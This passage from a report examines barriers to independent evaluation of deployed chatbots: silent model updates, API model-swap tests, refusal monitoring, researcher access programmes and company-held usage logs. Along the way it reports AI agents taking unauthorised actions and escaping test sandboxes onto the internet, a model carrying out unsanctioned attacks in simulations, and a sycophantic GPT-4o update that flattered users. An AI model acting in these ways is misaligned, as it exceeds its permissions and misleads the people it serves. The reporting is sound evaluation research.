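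The time of day seems to matter much less. Wang and colleagues checked 50,173 timestamped answers and found that the hour explained less than 0.11% of the variation in correctness after they accounted for the question, benchmark and route. The day of the week explained less than 0.04%. This makes it less likely that busy servers routinely lower accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a lasting change when a company updates its product.

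### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One unannounced update is unusually well documented because OpenAI had to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each typically combined many small changes that staff had tested separately.

The April update added a reward signal (a score that steers training towards some replies and away from others) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings tend to favour agreeable replies. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

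OpenAI's tests before release had not caught this. The automated test results generally looked good, and a small group of customers who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. It launched the update because of the customer trial results, a decision it later called wrong. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model could do well on all three.

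| Date in 2025 | "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier model, with a small group of customers trying the new one |
| 24–25 April | Gradual switch to the new model |
| 26–27 April | New model |
| Late 27 April to 28 April | New model with a revised system prompt |
| 28–29 April | Gradual return to the earlier model |

A team that tested "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" during that week could have averaged answers from at least three configurations. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes gave too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

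OpenAI also saw some cases where a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers who switch memory off to get cleaner results could therefore underestimate the problem for some users.

### A test for swapped or altered models

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change without the company's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting changes made by companies that sell API access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. To save money or add features, these companies may quantize a model, train it further or add a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written) without telling customers. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, a researcher can run a reference copy and compare its output with the API's.

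1. The researcher chooses a set of prompts. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
2. The researcher collects an average of ten completions per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the API, at the same temperature. That makes 250 from each.
3. A program compares pairs of completions of the same prompt, position by position, and counts the matches.
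4. The program averages these similarities within the reference sample (*s<sub>PP</sub>*), within the API sample (*s<sub>QQ</sub>*) and between the two samples (*s<sub>PQ</sub>*).
5. It combines the averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy: MMD = *s<sub>PP</sub>* + *s<sub>QQ</sub>* − 2*s<sub>PQ</sub>*.
6. It shuffles the completions between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the researcher concludes that the API serves something different.

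For example, if the average similarity is 0.30 within the reference sample, 0.34 within the API sample and 0.25 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero.

With 250 completions from each side, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which changes the output very little. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected when an unrelated model was substituted, but it detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

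In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from nine companies, accepting either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful. They flagged 11: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. One Perplexity service differed from Meta's published model about as much as that model differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect output, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, a connection disclosed in the paper.

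A failed test does not show that a service is worse. In the coding tasks, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (*R*² = 0.39). No one can repeat the whole audit, because Anyscale, one of the nine companies, withdrew its service that August.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One provider's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both gave answers statistically different from the official models' on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

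Each of Gao's audits cost less than a dollar, and five people could type 250 prompts into ChatGPT in a day. But OpenAI does not publish the weights of ChatGPT's models, so outsiders have no reference copy. They could compare this month's answers with last month's, but a large difference would show only that something in the product had changed, not whether it was the model, the system prompt or another layer.

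### A running record of refusals

Repeatedly asking a model the same questions can at least show when a change happened. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, introduced AI Watchman, which tracks refusals this way. Every two weeks it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and publishes each model's refusal rate. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone leaves little besides the subject to trigger a refusal. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

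Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. OpenAI had not announced any change of policy on abortion. The Texas legislature passed a bill on abortion pills that week, but the researchers acknowledge that any link is speculation.

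These percentages come from at most ten pages per topic, so the rise for Israel amounted to about four pages and GPT-5's rise for abortion to two. To rule out chance, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 on some of the pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused an unrelated page called "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the monitor had recorded no refusal for that page. These results show that the September refusals were not due to chance. But the researchers did not run the same repeats before the rise, so the comparison over time still depends on single runs.

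The monitor's own method also changed on 15 August, when it began shortening and retrying pages that a GPT model had refused as too long. It counts only explicit refusals. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek's model once produced a statement of the Chinese government's position instead, which would not count as a refusal. A falling refusal rate could therefore mean that a model now repeats more texts as asked, or that it changes or omits material without notice.

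For ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues publish results only from an approximation built with OpenAI's API. They count a page as refused if either the GPT model or OpenAI's separate moderation filter rejects it. The approximation leaves out the chatbot's system prompt, memory and router. Even so, running the monitor weekly for a year would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees. Repeating every question 100 times would raise that to more than $1 million.

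### What a version label would fix

Companies have good reasons to change and personalise their products. OpenAI says that real-world use helps it find problems its tests miss. Because it could change the system prompt overnight, it reduced the harm from the April update before it could replace the model. If it had frozen the product for researchers, the flattering version would have stayed online. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, argued that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Personalisation can also make answers safer, for example when a chatbot remembers that a user is allergic to penicillin.

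Labelling every answer with a code that identifies the checkpoint, the system prompt and the filters would remove some of these problems for researchers without stopping the updates. Researchers who got opposite results in August and October could check whether the company had replaced the model. A team working through the last week of April 2025 could have analysed each configuration separately. Two accounts in different experiments would show different codes if the experiments changed any of those parts. A label for the model alone would be less useful, since it would not have shown OpenAI's emergency change on 27 April, which altered only the system prompt.

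Even a complete label would not show which stored facts about a user had influenced an answer, and researchers would still need to repeat questions to distinguish real differences from chance. They would also have to trust the company to apply the label correctly, though they could look for unreported changes by comparing new answers with saved ones. Once a company retires a version, later researchers can use its label to identify which model an earlier study tested, but they can no longer run the study again.

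## Who receives special access, and to what

Companies can lift some of these limits for researchers they choose. They can waive API fees, supply a model before its release, relax its filters or explain how they built the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have programmes for researchers, but most participants only get free use of products already on sale. A few organisations get greater access under separate agreements.

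### Credit and subscriptions

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer about $1,000 of API credit to people who study AI. OpenAI's list of suggested topics is broad and includes misuse, effects on society and fairness in "specific, deployed contexts". Anthropic limits its credit to safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* Google offers cloud credit to academics in general, not just those who evaluate AI. Its *Application guidelines* require a research proposal and a cost estimate.

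In July 2026 OpenAI added a programme for researchers who want to use ChatGPT in their own fields. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises free access to 10,000 people at first and to 100,000 through 2027.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, other research organisations and non-profits | Up to $1,000 of API credit, valid for 12 months | Studying AI's risks, deployment and social effects |
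| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on AI safety and alignment | $1,000 of API credit, rarely more | Studying topics that Anthropic ranks highly |
| Google Cloud research credits | Academic staff, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students in listed countries | Cloud credit, up to $1,000 for a PhD student | Academic research in general |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Researchers at selected universities with a high level of research activity | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, with higher usage limits | Using AI to do research |

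A $1,000 grant would pay for about 30 runs of the 7,290 prompts that Wang and colleagues gave each system, at the API prices for GPT-5.3 Chat. It would pay for only about a month of weekly runs of AI Watchman, the refusal monitor.

The grants also cover only API use. Anthropic excludes its web app from the programme, and OpenAI's credit applies to models that anyone can pay to use. A grant therefore covers the cost of an API test, but the API still differs from the chatbot.

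### Conditions on researchers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts grant holders from its usage policy. Anthropic warns that its enforcement staff will act when an organisation's prompts reach the usual violation thresholds, even if the organisation is red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* advises researchers to appeal if they think their work got them banned.

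Anthropic describes two ways around its rule. Researchers who want to study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. Only researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can use the other route, which is to ask that employee to request an exemption. If the company approves, it marks their account as exempt.

An exemption also changes what the evaluator is testing. With filters relaxed, an evaluator can learn what the model can do, but not how often the filters would have stopped an ordinary customer. To measure the filters' effect, the evaluator needs access to both the relaxed version and the ordinary one, and must put the same questions to each.

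The programmes impose few explicit conditions on publication. OpenAI asks applicants for API credit to read its sharing and publication policy first. Anthropic lists no publication condition for its credit, and OpenAI announced none for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers.

Access to unreleased models has come with tighter terms. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early API access to models including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted use to safety research and allowed OpenAI to review researchers' prompts and the models' answers. The terms did not require researchers to give feedback, but they allowed OpenAI to withdraw any feature without notice, so researchers had no assurance that they could finish a study.

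Anthropic's credit programme offers no unreleased models, which the company reserves for what it calls a very limited number of partnerships that test models before release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, outside evaluators may receive versions with or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the card.

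### Using ChatGPT and evaluating it

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is the only one of the four programmes that provides a chatbot, but it is meant for work such as analysing genomes, checking proofs and drafting grant applications. R&D World, a trade magazine, distinguishes it from the Researcher Access Program, which gives API credit to individual projects. Applicants must describe their research and how they plan to use ChatGPT in it. Each successful applicant may invite up to four collaborators from the same institution.

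Participants could type test questions into their accounts, but the results might not apply to the free product. At launch they had GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and could submit longer documents than usual, whereas free users who choose "Think" get GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI also did not announce an exemption from its ban on extracting answers automatically. A hundred thousand scientists may report many errors in their own fields to OpenAI. Their reports would help the company improve its models, but would not produce an error rate without a common set of questions or a record of the correct answers.

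### Models for selected customers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was available to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend widely used software. The two have the same weights, but Fable has additional classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model or developing advanced AI. Anthropic kept this division in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

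The chatbot app and the API also respond differently when one of Fable's classifiers detects a forbidden topic. In the app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, although developers can opt in to the same substitution.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a benchmark's questions set off the classifiers. Fable answers a share *a<sub>F</sub>* of the other questions correctly, and Opus would answer a share *a<sub>O</sub>* of the blocked ones correctly. If the researcher counts a blocked request as a wrong answer, the scores are

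App: (1 − *f*)*a<sub>F</sub>* + *f a<sub>O</sub>*

API: (1 − *f*)*a<sub>F</sub>*

With *f* = 0.2, *a<sub>F</sub>* = 0.9 and *a<sub>O</sub>* = 0.8, the app scores 88% and the API 72%. Neither figure is the underlying model's score. Only someone with access to Mythos could measure how that model performs on the blocked questions. Anthropic reports each substitution, so researchers can at least count the substitutions and publish separate results for questions with and without them.

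### The hidden limit on AI development

The first version of Fable did not notify users when one of its classifiers was triggered. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The company has since rewritten that passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original, which described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the software and hardware systems used to train them. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

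Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, posted on the day of the release, Lambert (2026) objected that some of the safety measures modified the model without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that other critics feared the secrecy would stop academics from benchmarking Fable.

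How much the limit could distort a benchmark score depended on the benchmark's subject. At a rate of 0.03%, a test of 7,290 ordinary prompts would have triggered the limit about twice, too rarely to change the score noticeably. But a test of whether Fable could help build a system for training large models might have triggered it on nearly every question. The evaluator would then have recorded a weak result with no way of knowing that Anthropic had caused it. Such tests matter for safety because several developers' risk assessments depend on how much a model could speed up AI research.

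Anthropic reversed the policy the evening after the launch. Willison (2026) reproduced its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. Using a hidden safeguard, which could be narrower and produce fewer false alarms, had allowed it to release Fable sooner. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From then on, requests about frontier development would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like requests about cybersecurity and biology.

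In the revised system card, dated 11 June, Anthropic says it kept the restriction itself because it worries about speeding up other developers that build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It adds that the classifiers should not affect most AI research. During the earlier protests over the hidden limit, Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He said this would increase the imbalance of power, as Goldman reported.

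Evaluators are better off with the visible version, even if it blocks more harmless questions by mistake. They can exclude or report an answer that Anthropic marks as coming from Opus, but they cannot correct for a weakened answer that looks genuine. One serious mistake came the day after the launch, when a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. Fable answered the question normally soon afterwards, so a biology benchmark run in the first days could have given a different result a week later.

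### Restrictions by the US government

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the new models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, attributes the order to national security concerns and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because complying user by user would have been difficult. Fable returned to general use on 1 July, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), but Mythos returned only for approved US organisations. For nearly three weeks, academic evaluators had no public route to test either form of the model.

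OpenAI also restricted its next release, GPT-5.6, giving it first to what it called "a small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with the government, according to Combs (2026) in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

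It is unclear how much choice the companies had. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government was dictating which organisations could use the most advanced models. But a White House official told Quartz (2026) that the White House did not approve releases and that the companies decided their timing and scope.

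OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relax some filters for vetted users, but security researchers have complained about these programmes. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told Begeek that answers were still inconsistent and that the limits could change almost daily. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as the Chinese GLM. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that a defender may have to exploit a bug to confirm that it is real, so a filter cannot cleanly separate defence from attack.

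Most of these people want to use AI to find flaws in other software, not to evaluate the AI itself. Their complaints are anecdotes from a few specialists. But a limit that changes from day to day would also undermine an evaluator's comparison of two models tested a week apart.

Vetted access to biology models carries legal duties too. OpenAI requires customers in its biology programme to cover the cost of other people's claims if the customers' use of their access breaches its terms. OpenAI can change those terms by posting a new version online, but the changes do not apply to past use.

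### The UK AI Security Institute

Government institutes also depend on voluntary agreements. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although comparable US organisations did receive it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first major model kept from the institute before launch. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before releasing it the same month.

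On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction, a White House request that both companies not give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Two days before the Politico report, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the request as covering these models. Neither company confirmed whether it had withheld them.

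The US government then dropped the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change does not require them to do so, and neither company immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment.

OpenAI evidently continued to cooperate with the institute. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports cybersecurity tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested the model with its safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. But OpenAI had released the model in mid-November, so the publication date does not show whether the institute received it before the public did. The tests also do not show whether Anthropic has resumed early access.

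Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than the American one. Governments should make independent safety testing mandatory, according to Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for the rights of creators whose work AI companies use, because an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The September request supports that argument, although the institute lost early access because of US policy, and no one has shown that a company withheld access because it disliked the institute's findings.

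### Projects that researchers gave up

Researchers had already dropped projects for want of access before these disputes. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They divided access into five kinds:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the probability of each token
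- fine-tuning, or training the model further
- inspecting its internal parts
- modifying those parts
- background information, such as training data and earlier versions

Interviewees had abandoned some lines of research, including studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, because they could not get suitable models. Other researchers could run their experiments but not explain the results, because they did not know how the developer had built or trained the model. Lack of access hindered evaluations less, since most needed only sampling. The interviews do not show what proportion of projects ended for lack of access.

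Bucknall and Trager proposed a special research API for trusted users. It would identify the model that answered, keep old versions available and permit fine-tuning. The first two features would partly solve the problem of unannounced updates. Anthropic's credit programme still excludes fine-tuning. Even the full proposal would help researchers study only the model, because none of the five kinds of access covers the parts of the product around it, such as a chatbot's router, memory or output filters.

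The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, published on 27 October 2026, reported that 72% of the independent AI researchers it surveyed named lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier. Respondents used the term "closed loop layers" for sealed parts of AI systems where the decisions are made, and said that even governments using the systems are often unaware that these parts are closed to inspection.

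The Coalition announced the 72% without saying how many people responded. If 50 people answered, random sampling alone would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points; with 200, it would be about six. The more important problem is that the Coalition surveyed its own members, which a larger sample would not fix. It describes them as researchers who take no funding from large technology companies, and it campaigns for laws that protect access to data and APIs. People who have struggled to get access have more reason to join such a group than people who get what they need from a company.

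The survey question was also about transparency, which is broader than access. A researcher might want to know what data a company used for training without wanting to test anything. The survey is good evidence that lack of openness is a common complaint among the Coalition's members, but it cannot show how common the complaint is among AI researchers as a whole or how many projects they abandoned.

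### The case for choosing who gets access

The companies' best argument for restricting access is security. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers seeking chemical or biological weapons. A university that received such a version would have to protect it from theft and from carelessness by its own staff.

A university department would also have to contain the model during tests, which even specialists have failed to do. In August 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. Anthropic later reviewed four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. On 1 October, the institute described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. Few university departments could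 match the institute's resources.

Limited staff time also restricts who gets access. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications for credit in a single week. One person spending 15 minutes on each of 2,000 applications would need more than 12 weeks of full-time work. OpenAI also has to check that applicants and their institutions are genuine. Supporting outside researchers who are using an unreleased model takes far more time than reading an application, so a company could not offer that access to everyone who asked.

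These arguments are strong for unreleased models and relaxed filters, but much weaker for the product that millions of people already use. A researcher who wants to ask ChatGPT 2,000 questions about chest pain through an ordinary account mainly needs permission to automate them, not a non-public version or a secure laboratory. None of the four programmes provides that permission.

### The case against it

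A company can influence what outsiders study by choosing which applications to accept. Anthropic funds the safety topics it considers most important, and it rejects applications without giving reasons. A study of whether Claude gives worse medical advice to uninsured people might not qualify. OpenAI lists a wider range of topics and explicitly invites work on fairness and social effects. Researchers can also pay for API access from other funds, but those with the smallest budgets depend most on the grants. OpenAI says it is especially interested in supporting these researchers.

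Grants can also make long studies difficult. OpenAI's credit expires after a year, and researchers who need more have to apply again. They cannot take the credit with them if they move to another university. A team that wants to track a chatbot's behaviour for five years cannot know whether the company will support the work after the first year.

Researchers may also soften their conclusions for fear of losing access. The terms make this fear reasonable, but its effects are hard to measure because criticism that researchers withhold leaves no record. At least one tester has published an unwelcome result and kept its access. On 28 September the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and by December it had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. But the institute has much more protection than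 a doctoral student with $1,000 of API credit, because it is backed by a government and OpenAI has commercial and political reasons to stay on good terms with it.

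## Records of real use that only companies hold

The companies' research programmes offer credit, subscriptions or early access to models, but not records of what ordinary customers ask and what the chatbot answers. Without those records, researchers can show that a chatbot fails in a certain way, but not how many people encounter the failure.

### From a failure rate to a number of people

Suppose researchers send a chatbot 1,000 messages from simulated users in crisis and it responds badly to 20 of them, a failure rate of 2%. If each real user in crisis has one such conversation a week, the number of people affected is

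*N* = *U* × *q* × *r*

where *U* is the number of weekly users, *q* is the share of them who have such a conversation and *r* is the failure rate. Testing can estimate *r*, but only the company can measure *q*.

The table sets *r* at 2% and *U* at 900 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users given in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The two middle rows use estimates of *q* from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The first and last rows are invented.

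| Kind of conversation | Share of weekly users | Users having it | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare topic | 0.0001% | 900 | 18 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 12,600 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 27,000 |
| Common topic | 5% | 45 million | 900,000 |

The same test result could therefore mean that 18 people a week encounter a failure, or that 900,000 do. The number also depends on how often each person returns to the subject. If everyone in the third row had five such conversations a week, and failures were independent, 9.6% of them, or about 130,000 people, would encounter at least one failure.

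The failure rate in a test may also differ from the rate in real use. In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time. Because OpenAI chose examples likely to produce bad answers, the remaining 9% does not measure how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users. The company warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic.

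OpenAI also measured real traffic and estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%. But it did not publish the rate before or after the update. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% would both be 65% reductions. If 1.35 million people each had one such conversation a week, about 47,000 of them would still get an unsatisfactory response in the first case and about 4,700 in the second.

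The estimates of *q* are uncertain too. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to find rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose the system flags 1,500 users per million, or 0.15%, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 users who show no sign of suicidal intent. About 1,000 of the 1,500 would then be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates with the estimates, so readers cannot correct the estimates for false alarms.

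Lists of incidents have the opposite gap, because they record failures but not how many conversations could have produced one. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with self-driving cars. A company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to report a crash, so a higher count does not show that its cars are more dangerous. A popular chatbot may likewise appear in more news stories than a worse one that few people use.

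### What companies record and publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only companies can see: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, data used for further training and the results of internal tests. The AI Disclosures Project's summary of the same research, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), adds records of which tools a chatbot used and when a safeguard activated. Such records could show OpenAI whether a filter, a router or the model caused the missing crisis notices in ChatGPT Health.

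Companies can also experiment on their users to establish what effects a product change has, which outsiders can rarely do. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on customers but described the trial only after it had withdrawn the update.

Companies publish much more about what people use chatbots for than about how often the answers cause harm. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's records, dating from May 2024 to June 2025. The researchers took one message from each conversation, but nobody on the team read any of the messages. An internal tool removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

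About 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work. Over the year, 10.2% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. An earlier ranking of uses, which Marc Zao-Sanders compiled by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, put therapy and companionship first, but Chatterji and colleagues think those sources were unrepresentative. Even so, 1.9% of the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in June 2025 is about 50 million.

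The sample left out business and university plans, users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and people who were not logged in. It also left out deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. These exclusions matter more for a study of harm than for one of the economy. Teenagers may be at particular risk, banned users include people who misused the product, and someone may delete a conversation because it was distressing.

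The categories mostly describe what the user wanted, not whether the answer was true or safe. One classifier estimated user satisfaction, but satisfaction is a poor indicator of safety, as the GPT-4o update showed.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series called Signals. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, type of request, region, age group and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. Anyone can download and reuse the figures in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI says Signals is meant to help governments, employers and teachers make decisions about work and training, but none of the published breakdowns counts harmful answers.

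Anthropic's usage reports rely on Clio, a tool that sorts Claude conversations into thousands of topics. According to Chatterji and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers checked its output by hand on 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 chosen at random. Programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations but only 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages. These percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that one company's records are a poor guide to another's users. Strauss and colleagues noted in 2025 that Clio covered people using Anthropic's app, not businesses using its API.

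Anthropic has published cases in which people used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. These cases show how people misuse Claude, but not how often.

Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's method. Chatterji and colleagues published most of the instructions they gave the classifiers. They also published the classifiers' labels for 100,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so anyone can compare those labels with their own reading of the messages. But outsiders cannot draw another sample from OpenAI's logs, see how the exclusions changed the results, or check whether the classifiers labeled private ChatGPT messages as accurately as public ones.

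### How much research covers AI in use

Strauss and colleagues also collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

They then searched the papers' titles and abstracts for terms related to eight high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they found matches in 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%). Only six corporate and 16 academic papers matched the terms for behavioural risks such as sycophancy, and none dealt with addiction or relationships between users and chatbots. Only four papers in the database addressed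 moderation and filtering.

The 4% counts papers by the words in their abstracts, so it does not measure how much corporate research studies deployed systems, although the researchers present it that way. A laboratory test of hallucinations counts if its abstract contains the right word, while a study of real ChatGPT logs might not. The 4% is also a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers, so it does not support the stronger claim in the AI Disclosures Project's summary that 96% of companies' safety publications stop before deployment.

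In a second, more relevant analysis, Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and found that only about 15–35% dealt substantively with AI after release. The range is wide partly because the models left many papers unclassified.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little commercial reason to publicise harm from their own products. That is plausible, but the share of relevant papers was only slightly higher at universities, which have no commercial chatbots to protect. The low share at universities could be due to a lack of data, or to a keyword search that missed relevant papers from both universities and companies.

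### Public conversations and donated chats

Researchers who cannot get a company's logs can use conversations that people have agreed to share. The conversations in WildChat, for example, came from a third-party chatbot that ran OpenAI's models through the API, and its users consented to publication. People who know that strangers will read their messages probably leave out their most private problems. The chatbot's answers may also differ from ChatGPT's because they came through the API.

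Researchers can get chats from the actual product if users donate them. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) explains that European users can request their personal data from an online service and pass it to researchers. But donors are self-selected. Half of the people who began a survey by Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo dropped out, though it only asked them to paste prepared questions into their own accounts. Donating years of private conversations requires far more trust.

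Suppose that 1% of users have had a harmful conversation. If 5% of those users donate their chats, compared with 20% of other users, only about 0.25% of donors will have had one. Now suppose researchers recruit through news stories about chatbot harm, and 40% of affected users donate, compared with 10% of other users. About 4% of donors will then have had a harmful conversation. Recruiting more people in the same way would narrow the margin of error around either figure but would not bring it closer to the true 1%.

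Donations also miss records that no longer exist. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, warn that social media posts may disappear before a user donates a record of them. A chatbot user can likewise delete a conversation before requesting the data. Donated chats are still valuable for studying how a harmful conversation develops, because they contain what real people wrote and how the product answered.

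### The EU's Digital Services Act

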